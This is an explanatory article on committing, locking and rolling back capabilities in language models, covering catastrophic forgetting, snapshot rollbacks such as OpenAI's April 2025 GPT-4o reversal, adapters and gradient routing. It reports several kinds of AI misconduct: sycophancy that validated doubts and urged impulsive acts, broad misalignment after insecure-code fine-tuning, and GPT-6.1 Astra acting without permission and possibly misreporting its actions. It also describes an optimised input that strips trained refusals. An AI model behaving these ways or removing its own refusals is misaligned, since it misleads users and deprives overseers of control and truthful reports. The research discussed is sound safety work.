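# Locking and rolling back learned capabilities in deployed AI models: what it guarantees and what it does not

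## What it means to commit, lock and roll back a learned capability

Version control records every change to a piece of software, so that programmers can work in parallel and restore an earlier version when a change goes wrong. Several recent proposals would extend the practice to trained AI models, one capability at a time. A capability is something a model can do, such as write code or answer virology questions. This is difficult because a model does not store its capabilities in separate files. Chaudhry (2026), in *Non-Interfering Weight Fields*, proposes a system in which developers could commit, extend, compose and roll back capabilities without retraining the model, and lock each one to protect it from later training. A company could then improve a deployed model's coding ability without risking its medical answers, and undo that improvement alone if it went badly.

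### Weights, fine-tuning and forgetting

A language model is a long calculation. It converts text into numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The multipliers are called weights. Training sets them by repeatedly comparing the model's output with the right answer and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights and the architecture (the fixed layout of the calculation) together determine the model's output for a given input. Mistral-7B, the open model in Chaudhry's experiments, has about 7.2 billion weights.

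Fine-tuning means further training an existing model, called the base model, on new data. Developers do it routinely because it costs far less than training a new model from scratch. But fine-tuning changes the same weights that produced the model's old abilities, so those abilities can get worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Chaudhry traces the problem back to 1989 work on neural networks.

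The smallest model that can forget has a single weight w, which multiplies its input x. Task A requires the output 2 when the input is 1, so it needs w = 2. Task B requires the output 12 when the input is 2, so it needs w = 6. Suppose the model has finished training on A, so w = 2, and now starts training on B. Each step closes 40% of the gap between w and 6.

| Steps of training on B | w (also the output on A; target 2) | Squared error on A | Output on B (target 12) | Squared error on B |
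|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.56 | 7.2 | 23.04 |
| 2 | 4.56 | 6.55 | 9.12 | 8.29 |
| 3 | 5.14 | 9.83 | 10.27 | 2.99 |
| Many | 6 | 16 | 12 | 0 |

The data for B contain nothing about A, so the damage comes entirely from the shared weight. Every step towards 6 moves the weight away from 2. Training on both tasks together does not help much either, because the best compromise, w = 5.2, leaves an error of 10.24 on A and 2.56 on B.

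A second weight, v, that counts only on task B makes a perfect solution possible. The output is then wx on A and wx + v on B, and with w = 2 and v = 8 the model does both tasks without error. But ordinary training on B, starting from w = 2 and v = 0, doesn't find this solution. It changes both weights, because that lowers the error on B fastest, and stops at w = 5.2 and v = 1.6. The model now does B perfectly, but its output on A is 5.2 instead of 2. It forgot A even though it had room for both tasks. To preserve A, the developer has to hold w fixed or keep examples of A in the training data.

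Real networks can forget old skills even when they have room for new ones, and also because they have run out of room. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a language model of 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. Under ordinary training, the model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. The forgetting disappeared when the researchers mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model itself had generated, so lack of room had not been the cause. They also fine-tuned two small models on Spanish while penalising any loss of English. The model originally trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish and kept its English. The one trained on 17,000 tokens per weight was nearly full and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

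For larger models, a common measure is perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Chaudhry fine-tuned all of Mistral-7B's weights on 4,000 general instructions and measured a perplexity of 3.85 on that kind of text. After a second round of fine-tuning, on 4,000 programming examples, perplexity on general instructions rose to 7.14.

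Losses on that scale are not typical in commercial practice. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after widely used kinds of further training, in almost 30 combinations and on 12 public benchmarks. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with heavier losses on questions about culture and, in some settings, large gains in mathematics and logic. Chaudhry's baseline, which used two rounds of narrow fine-tuning with no precautions, is closer to a worst case.

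Fine-tuning can also alter behaviour that has no visible connection with the new data. Behaviour here means what a model does on a stated range of inputs, including its refusals and style. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazi ideology or claiming that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers had selected those questions, so the 20% figure does not estimate the rate in everyday use. Fine-tuning in general is unlikely to explain the effect, because it did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure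 code when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it.

### Five operations borrowed from software

The vocabulary of version control carries over to models fairly directly.

| Operation | In software | For a learned capability |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Record a change to the files as a fixed version | Record a capability as a fixed version, which later versions must preserve or match in a comparison |
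| Lock | Make a file read-only, or pin a program to one version of a library | Constrain later training so that a committed capability stays as it was |
| Extend | Add a feature in a new release without breaking existing ones | Train in a new capability while keeping the committed ones |
| Compose | Merge two branches, or call two libraries from one program | Use separately learned capabilities together in one model |
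| Roll back | Return to an earlier version | Return the model, or one part of it, to an earlier version |

The toy model shows two limits of the analogy with version control. To commit task A, a developer could record the weight (w = 2) or the behaviour (input 1 gives output 2), which are different records. Locking also takes more work, because a source file stays the same unless someone edits it, while training on task B can change a weight that both tasks use. The developer has to build the lock, either by holding w at 2 and training only v, or by adding a penalty whenever the output on A drifts from 2. The penalty is weaker because a large enough gain on B can outweigh it.

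Rolling back training on B would mean returning w to 2, but nobody can work out that earlier value from the current 6 alone, because training on B takes w to 6 from any starting value. Konduru (2026) argues in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* that once training has overwritten shared weights, no general procedure restores the earlier behaviour exactly unless someone kept a snapshot, an exact saved copy of the weights. Retraining may come close, but the result isn't guaranteed to behave identically. Konduru proposes leaving the base model unchanged and putting each change in separate weights that an operator can unload. Chaudhry uses "rolls back" more loosely to mean lifting the lock on a capability, which lets later training overwrite the capability but doesn't restore anything.

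Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), who built versioned skills for simulated robots, write in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that the software vocabulary transfers directly to learned skills but the mechanisms do not. An ordinary program has a declared interface, and a test on a fixed input settles whether it works. A retrained skill comes with no list of what changed, and its developers can judge it only by statistics over many trials. Reverting a software service restores a state that engineers know to be good, whereas reverting a skill restores weights whose competence depends on surroundings that may have changed since training.

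### From whole models to single capabilities

Version control for models began as a way for researchers to keep their work organized. *Towards Unified Data and Lifecycle Management for Deep Learning* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2016) described researchers who tracked dozens of near-identical networks in spreadsheets and temporary folders. To manage these networks, the paper introduced dlv, a command-line tool with commands such as "commit", "copy", "archive" and "diff". A version in dlv was a whole network, with its layout, weights, training record and accompanying files.

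In *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2021) observed that popular models stayed exactly as released until something better replaced them, and asked readers to imagine Python frozen at its first release. Raffel wanted a community of contributors to propose small changes to a model's weights, and maintainers to test and merge them. The proposal also adapted semantic versioning, in which a version number signals how disruptive a release is. A patch release would change some weights without significantly harming the tasks the model supports, a minor release might change the architecture while keeping most of the weights, and a major release could replace everything.

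In this scheme, backward compatibility means that the model maintains its performance on targeted tasks, which is a much looser promise than programmers usually make. A later version of the essay, *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, acknowledges this, citing software researcher Christian Kästner's remark that a model is judged by whether it is acceptable rather than correct in the programmer's sense.

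Raffel and others then built *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023), which extends Git, the version control system most programmers use, to treat a model as a collection of weight groups and store only the groups that change. In a trial on a model with 3 billion weights, recording one small fine-tuning update took 0.27 gigabytes instead of 11.4. Git-Theta can also list which groups differ between two versions and merge two contributors' work by averaging their weights. Programmers can often tell from a list of changed lines what a program will now do differently, but a list of changed weight groups doesn't show how the model's behavior will change. In the trial, for example, a commit meant to teach one language task slightly lowered the score on another.

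*MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) tracks families of models in a graph that records which model derives from which. Developers can use the graph to trace a fault to its origin and automatically update the descendants.

Everyday practice has remained cruder than these tools allow. Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024) studied over 200,000 commits on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* A commit there may change the weights, or only a configuration file or the documentation. The researchers found that only a little over 550 of the roughly 380,000 models on the site in November 2023 had tagged releases.

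In all of this work, the versioned object is a model or a set of files. The 2026 proposals version smaller units. Qin and colleagues give each robot skill its own weights and version number, Konduru gives each adaptation a detachable set of weights, and Chaudhry commits a region in a learned space of capabilities. It is then harder to assume that skills will work together, because separately learned skills still act through a shared model. In the experiments in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), two learned blocks that performed the same operation alone were not always interchangeable when combined with other blocks.

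### Three meanings of "unchanged"

A developer who says a capability has not changed may mean that the model's weights are the same, that it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, or that it behaves the same way in use. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

An investigator looking into an incident, or a customer who approved a particular version, needs to know exactly which model was running. Comparing weights can establish this without running the model. Identical weights also give identical output probabilities if the architecture, input and numerical precision are the same. Nearly identical weights don't guarantee this. Git-Theta is designed to ignore tiny numerical differences between files, and Kandpal and colleagues caution that a difference too small for their check to detect could still change predictions. In the worst case, ruling that out would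 mean running the model on every input it might receive, which they call intractable.

**The model gives the same outputs on the same inputs.** This matters to engineers whose software reads the model's answers, and to testers who want last month's results to remain valid. The weights can change as long as these outputs stay the same. In the two-weight model, v can go from 0 to 8 without affecting task A. The claim covers only a particular list of inputs, and outputs on other inputs may have changed in any way.

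The usual measure here is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models assign to each possible output and is zero only when those probabilities are identical. If the old model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and the new one gives 60% and 40%, the divergence from old to new is about 0.23, even though "yes" remains the likelier answer in both. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found the same relation on one dataset, but on another, a larger divergence often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. That result is weak, with only six data points for each model and task, but it is enough to make it unsafe to release a model based on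 its divergence without rerunning the old tests.

An equal benchmark score proves even less than equal outputs do. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly before and after an update may have started getting a tenth of the questions wrong and a different tenth right. Harmon and colleagues therefore count losses and gains question by question. They also correct for guessing, because a model that guessed at random on two-option questions both times would get about a quarter of them right before the update and wrong after it, which would look like forgetting.

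**The same conduct in use.** Whoever is responsible for harm to the public needs the model to keep refusing what it used to refuse and keep giving sound advice, in conversations nobody scripted in advance. This requirement is less strict than equal outputs in that the wording of a refusal can vary, but it is far more demanding overall because it covers inputs that are on no test list. Testers who had checked the fine-tuned GPT-4o only on programming would have found the insecure code and missed the changes in its other behavior. Identical weights don't guarantee the same conduct either. Qin and colleagues point out that editing an agent's instructions or tools leaves its trained weights unchanged, yet the agent may then act quite differently.

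## Rolling back a whole model from a saved copy

The simplest way to undo an update is to save a copy of the model beforehand and redeploy that copy. This restores every weight, so nobody has to know which weights hold which capability. Developers of commercial models already do this, and OpenAI has described one case in some detail.

### Save, deploy, detect, redirect

Before training an update, the developer saves every weight to a file, along with the settings needed to run the model. At two bytes per weight, a copy of Mistral-7B takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The largest commercial models take up far more space, but storage costs little compared with training.

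A commercial model runs as many identical copies on many machines, and a program called a load balancer sends each request to one of them. To deploy new weights, operators typically load them onto some of the machines, give those machines a small share of the requests, and raise the share if nothing goes wrong. A rollback starts only after a person or an automatic monitor notices a fault. The operators then load the snapshot back onto the machines and redirect requests to it until the new version receives none. While both versions are running, two people who ask the same question at the same moment may get answers from different models.

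Restoring a saved copy is exact because it only copies stored numbers and involves no training. Engineers can compare the restored file with the saved one bit by bit. In the one-weight model from the previous section, loading a snapshot taken before training on task B returns w from 6 to 2. The squared error on task A falls from 16 to 0, and the error on task B rises back to 64.

Rolling back to a snapshot takes every improvement made since the developer saved it out of service, including safety work and other changes unrelated to the fault. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise and support people in distress more reliably. If OpenAI had later returned to the September version because of a fault in the model's coding ability, people in distress would also have got the older responses again. The loss need not be permanent,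 because the developer still has the faulty version and can try to repair it, but that requires more training and another release.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. An update released that month made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update also led the model to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest account of the episode, published a week after the release.

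OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For these updates, its staff often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in a single model. The training included reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weight of these signals affects how the finished model behaves.

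The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so their feedback probably amplified the shift.

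Two changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose an honest answer scores 4 points higher than a flattering one. If one change narrows the gap by 3 points and another narrows it by 2, the honest answer stays ahead after either change alone. After both, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher and training starts to favour it, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

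OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and the results generally looked good. Its offline evaluations ran the model on prepared questions about mathematics, coding, personality and other areas. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them recalled that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

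The launch checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but research on related problems had not yet become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to their impression, which it later called "the wrong call".

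| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors early use and feedback, and by Sunday concludes that the behaviour is not acceptable |
| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changes the system prompt as a stopgap |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback to the previous version |
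| Tuesday 29 April | Free users are back on the old version, and paying users follow |

The system prompt is the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Changing it doesn't alter the weights and takes effect much sooner than replacing a model, so OpenAI changed it to reduce the harm while preparing the rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Free and paying users got the old model back at different times (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI had taken about three days from the start of the rollout to determine that it should reverse the update.

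The cause is less certain than the dates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, whereas OpenAI's own post attributes the problem to several changes acting together. OpenAI describes no experiment in the post that removed the changes one at a time. But it could roll back without knowing which explanation was right, which is an advantage of restoring a whole model.

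### Which snapshot to restore

OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, released in late March and called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. GG could have been sycophantic and still more balanced than HH. OpenAI chose not to restore an older version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

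The company's release notes give an idea of what it would have lost.

| Version restored | Advertised improvements lost, compared with the version of 25 April |
|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | Better choice of when to save memories; April's gains in science and mathematics problems |
| 29 January 2025 | All of the above, plus cleaner code, better technical problem-solving and closer following of complex instructions |
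| 20 November 2024 | All of the above, plus knowledge of events up to June 2024 and better understanding of images |

A developer who restores an old snapshot also gives up improvements that nobody has written down. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that it would like to explain exactly how the responses had changed, but that measuring such changes in detail was still an area of research.

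The ideal repair in April 2025 would have kept the March version's mathematical ability and restored the manner of an earlier version, but no saved copy had both. Proposals to version capabilities separately, such as Chaudhry's, are meant to make this kind of repair possible.

### Other rollbacks

Microsoft had a similar problem a few months earlier with Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. After it moved the service to PR16, a new version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, users complained that the pictures looked cartoonish and lifeless. In Microsoft's own tests, PR16 had been "a bit better on average" than its predecessor, PR13, according to Neowin. After reproducing some of the reported problems, the company decided to go back to PR13 until it could fix them.

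This rollback was far slower than OpenAI's. On 8 January 2025 Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, wrote that all Pro users were back on PR13, along with about 25% of the requests that used "boosts", credits for faster generation. Windows Central reported that the process had begun more than a week earlier and would take another two to three weeks. Ribas did not explain why it was so slow. Counting from the decision, then, a rollback can take from a day to about a month, even when the old weights are saved.

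OpenAI rolled back another model that June. It had deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to improve the length of the model's responses. Less than a week later, its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, and the company withdrew the snapshot. The one-sentence announcement omits the size of the increase and what the flagged content was. Still, this is a documented case of a monitor detecting the fault, whereas the GPT-4o and Bing cases had depended heavily on complaints.

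Operators can also restore a saved model for reasons other than a fault. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users objected to losing the older model. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users within about a week. GPT-5 also remained available. Keeping both models avoids the main drawback of a rollback, which is losing the newer model's improvements, but the operator has to maintain both, and anyone who picks the old one gets its faults too.

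Some widely reported reversals did not change the model's weights. In April 2026, Anthropic withdrew a system-prompt instruction that had made Claude Code, its programming tool, worse at coding. Restoring an older snapshot of the model would not have helped, because the fault was in the system prompt.

### What restoring the weights leaves in place

A rollback changes what the model will do next but does not undo what the faulty version already did. This matters more as models become able to act. In the spring of 2025, most of GPT-4o's output was text for the person using it. By August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, ChatGPT could complete tasks on some websites where the user had signed in, and could start work by itself when a Gmail message arrived or a proposed code change on GitHub was updated. If a faulty version submits a form or deletes a file, loading the old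 weights does not retract the form or recover the file. Somebody has to find out what the model did and, where possible, reverse it in each outside system.

OpenAI tries to limit such damage in advance. Some actions wait for the user's approval, and since September 2025 the company has instructed its models, through its guidelines, to prefer reversible approaches and to minimise and disclose irreversible ones. These precautions depend partly on the model following them, and an update can make it less likely to do so. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model regressed on honesty about its own actions and on asking permission. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model would push ahead with tasks without asking and sometimes turn to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI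 caught the fault before release, so it had nothing to roll back. If the model had been released, a rollback would have stopped further unauthorised actions, but users would still have had to find the earlier ones, which the model might not have reported truthfully.

Rolling back a model also leaves the text it has already published in place. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that in July 2025 a faulty update to the software around Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was live for 16 hours before the operators disabled the bot. The operators can delete Grok's public replies on X, but they cannot delete other people's copies or make readers forget what they read.

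A model's text can also end up in the training data of later models. OpenAI fine-tunes on example responses written by humans or existing models, and it also trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a developer trained a new model on answers or ratings collected during a faulty week, the model could pick up the fault even if its starting weights were clean. To prevent this, the developer needs a record of which version wrote each answer so that it can filter out the bad ones. A smaller problem of the same kind can occur within conversations. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models. If a restored model took over a conversation this way, its input would include the faulty version's replies, which could influence what it writes next.

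OpenAI could withdraw HH from everyone because ChatGPT's users reach the model through OpenAI's servers. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights it released in August 2025 for others to download, run and customise on their own machines. If OpenAI found a serious flaw in one of them, it could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but anyone who had downloaded the flawed version could keep using it, modify it and pass it on.

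Users' habits are harder to trace. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. We can't tell from these cases how much harm was done by HH, which was fully deployed for only a few days, or how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But the cases include harm that no later version can reverse. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

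Users' attachment to a model can also make it harder to retire. When OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a revolt by its admirers, who objected partly because they found its replacement cold. OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

### When every saved copy has the flaw

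A rollback cannot begin until somebody notices a fault. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a fairly easy case, because the flattery was obvious and users complained about it publicly within days. Anthropic had more trouble in 2026 with the problems in Claude Code, including the system-prompt instruction. It began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, or reproduce the faults in its tests or through its staff's use of the product.

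Rare flaws are even harder to detect. If one appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 typical conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. In a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, the same flaw would appear 10,000 times daily.

An undetected flaw also carries over into later snapshots, because each new version usually starts from an earlier one. Suppose a flaw enters in version 4 and the developer discovers it in version 9. The last clean copy is version 3, although versions 4 to 8 may also look safe to restore. Returning to version 3 means giving up six updates. If the developer keeps only the five most recent snapshots, no clean copy is left.

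Old snapshots can at least help the developer find where the flaw began. Once they have a reliable test for it, they can run the test on saved versions that passed every check at the time. In this example, the test would find the flaw in version 5 but not in version 3, and then find it in version 4, which shows that it began there. Programmers search the history of their code in the same way. The method works only if the flaw remained in every version after it first appeared. It identifies the update that introduced the flaw, but not which change within that update caused it.

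Some flaws are present in every earlier version of a model because they come from the way its developer has always trained models. Sycophancy may be partly of this kind. Experts who spoke to Goldman (2025) just after the GPT-4o rollback considered it an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. Reverting the update removed the most obvious sycophancy from ChatGPT, but the restored version still had a milder form. The larger improvement came in August with GPT-5, a newly trained model that was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

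## Keeping a capability in a part that can be removed

Restoring a snapshot undoes every change made since the developer saved it. To undo one change alone, a developer can keep that change in its own set of weights from the start and later remove only those weights. Some methods add the removable part to a finished model, so it can hold only what the model learns afterward. Others build it in during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text.

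### Low-rank adapters

A language model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. In each layer, the model multiplies its input x, which is itself a list of numbers, by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the numbers in W. An adapter leaves W alone and adds a small extra calculation next to it. In the commonest kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the output becomes

Wx + BAx

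where A and B are two thin new matrices, and training changes only those. Most implementations also multiply BAx by a fixed constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An A with 16 rows and a B with 16 columns contain about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. It limits what the adapter can learn, because A first reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B has to build the whole correction out of those.

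The operator detaches the adapter by leaving out the term BAx. The layer then computes Wx with the same W as before, so the base model is restored exactly. In the two-weight model from the first section, v can serve as the adapter while w stays at 2. Deleting v after training on task B returns the output on B from 12 to 4 and doesn't affect task A.

The restoration is exact only while the operator stores W and the adapter separately. To save computation, operators often add BA into W before deployment. Subtracting BA later may not recover the original W, because computers round the results of arithmetic. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits stores 0.123 + 1.01 as 1.13, and subtracting 1.01 from that gives 0.12 instead of 0.123.

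Detaching an adapter also restores only the base model, not an earlier version of the adapter. If a developer trains a customer-service adapter in March, trains it further in June, and then finds the June version faulty, detaching it removes the March training too. Restoring the March version requires a saved copy of that adapter. This is still a snapshot, but the file is perhaps a hundredth the size of the model, and restoring it doesn't affect any other adapter.

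### Konduru's test of reversibility

Konduru, whose argument about overwritten weights appeared in the first section, generalises the adapter into what the paper calls reversible behavioural learning. The model has core weights θ and behavioural weights φ. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the core, turning (θ, φ) into (θ′, φ). Reversible learning freezes θ and stores everything the model learns afterwards in the behavioural weights, which gives (θ, φ′). An "unload" operation then removes φ′, leaving only the core, (θ, ∅). LoRA is one way to do this, but any separate, removable set of weights would work.

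To measure how well a rollback works, Konduru defines a Recoverability Factor:

RF = 1 − D(original, restored) / D(original, adapted)

D is the KL divergence between two models' output probabilities, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. If fine-tuning moves the model 0.8 away from the original and the rollback leaves it 0.2 away, RF is 0.75. RF is 1 for a perfect rollback and 0 for one that leaves the distance unchanged. The paper gives the range as 0 to 1, but the formula goes negative if the rollback leaves the model further from the original than fine-tuning did.

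Konduru tested two open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights. When Konduru altered the core weights directly, the divergence from the original model rose with the strength of the change, from 0.17 to 14.7 on the smaller model and from 0.36 to 15.6 on the larger one. RF was 0 in every case. When the changes were in behavioural weights and the software unloaded those weights, the divergence fell below one millionth and RF was 1. Konduru concludes that recoverability depends on where a model stores what it learns, and that better training methods can't provide it.

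These scores follow almost entirely from the set-up. In the reversible arm, θ stays in memory the whole time, so the operator has an exact copy of the original weights. In the other arm, Konduru changed θ and kept no copy, so the "restored" model is just the adapted model. The two divergences in the formula are therefore equal, and RF is 1 − 1 = 0. With a snapshot, that arm would also have scored 1, because the paper proves that identical weights give zero divergence. The experiment confirms that unloading worked on these models, but it provides little evidence about how recoverable fine-tuned models are in practice, since developers normally keep snapshots.

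Some of the reported numbers can't be right. Besides KL divergence, the paper uses Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a related measure that treats the two models symmetrically. As Konduru notes, JS divergence cannot exceed log 2, which is about 0.69, yet the paper lists 9.63 for a partly removed adapter. Three other JS entries are too large for the KL divergences listed beside them. For example, if the KL divergence is 0.0019, the JS divergence can be at most about 0.022, but the paper lists 0.0435.

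The recoverability scores also conflict. One table gives weight changes an RF of 0, but another gives them 30% on the 1.5-billion model, 40% on the 3-billion model and 10% on a 7-billion model that the description of the experiments doesn't mention. The paper reports that recoverability gets worse as models grow, although it rises between the first two sizes. These conflicts are a reason not to rely on the paper's figures for partial removal or for the effect of size. They don't affect the basic point that removing an adapter restores a frozen base, which needs no experiment.

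The Recoverability Factor could still be useful as a routine check after detaching an adapter, for instance to catch one that somebody had merged into W by mistake. Konduru also proposes measuring the remaining divergence for each prompt, since an average over many prompts can hide a few where the old behaviour has not come back.

### Squeezing a fine-tuned behaviour into fewer weights

An adapter has to be in place before training starts. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, start instead from a model that has already had ordinary fine-tuning, and then compress the change. They write the model's weights as

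W = W₀ + M ⊙ ΔW

where W₀ is the base model, ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to each weight, and M is a mask of zeros and ones. The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of M multiplies the matching entry of ΔW, so a 1 keeps that change and a 0 discards it. With M all ones, the result is the fully fine-tuned model. With M all zeros, it is exactly the base model.

The mask gives each row and each column a switch, and a change survives only if both of its switches are on. In a three-by-three grid, switching off one row and one column leaves four of the nine changes. Training turns off as many switches as it can while keeping the error on the fine-tuned task below a fixed limit. It also adjusts the surviving changes to compensate for the discarded ones. Lin and colleagues found that this adjustment let them discard 2.4 to 2.9 times as much as choosing a mask alone. They call the surviving part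 a carrier.

In the simplest test, the researchers fine-tuned four open models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, to answer "I don't know" to every instruction. After ordinary fine-tuning, all four did so 100% of the time. After compression set 38% to 78% of the mask to zero, they still did so at least 97.5% of the time.

A literary style was much harder to compress. The researchers fine-tuned the same models to write like Shakespeare and had another language model score the results from 0 to 5.

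| Model | Share of mask set to zero | Base model | Full fine-tuning | Compressed carrier | Carrier with reversing input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41% | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 55% | 0.01 | 1.73 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.07 | 1.75 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Vicuna-7B | 30% | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Even full fine-tuning produced only a faint Shakespearean style, and the carriers kept between a third and two-thirds of it. Lin and colleagues suggest that a style involves more of the network than a fixed reply does. If so, a behaviour that shows up in every sentence may be poorly suited to a small removable part.

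An operator who can edit the model can undo the behaviour by setting the mask to zero, which restores the base model exactly. The last column of the table shows a second method, a specially optimised input that suppresses the behaviour without changing the weights. It cut the rate of "I don't know" answers to 1% or less, and the Shakespeare scores to roughly the base level. The result only approximates the base model, because on the Shakespeare version of the DeepSeek model the same input lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 55% to 37%.

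The researchers also reversed trained refusals, which shows that gathering a safety behaviour into a small part of the network makes it easier to remove, including for someone who shouldn't. Models with ordinary, spread-out fine-tuning stayed further from their base versions under the same treatment. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest leaving safety changes spread out, or not releasing compressed models. Spreading changes out helps a developer who wants to lock a refusal in place but hinders one who wants to roll back a writing style.

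### Routing what a model learns

With adapters and carriers, developers can remove only what fine-tuning added. If a base model was pretrained on thousands of virology papers, detaching a virology adapter does not remove what it learned from them. The most direct way to prevent this is data filtering, or leaving the papers out of pretraining. But a filtered model can't provide that knowledge to any user, so a company that wants to offer it to vetted laboratories has to train a second model.

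Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, controls which of a model's weights each training example can change. In ordinary training, the computer calculates a gradient for each weight after every example, showing which way and how strongly to shift that weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by a number that depends on the example. Multiplying by 1 gives ordinary training, and multiplying by 0 stops the example from changing that weight. The model still uses all its weights to make the prediction.

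In the two-weight model, the developer would multiply w's gradient by 0 whenever the example comes from task B. Then only v learns task B, while w can still learn from examples of task A.

For their first test in a language model, Cloud and colleagues used a single word, "California". They trained a model with 303 million weights and let the word affect only one of the many numbers that each middle layer passes to the next. Afterwards that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had routed only "California". They call this absorption. Once part of the network has become useful for a subject, it also helps to predict related text that they had not routed there. This reduces the error on that text, so training pushes the rest of the network less to learn the same thing.

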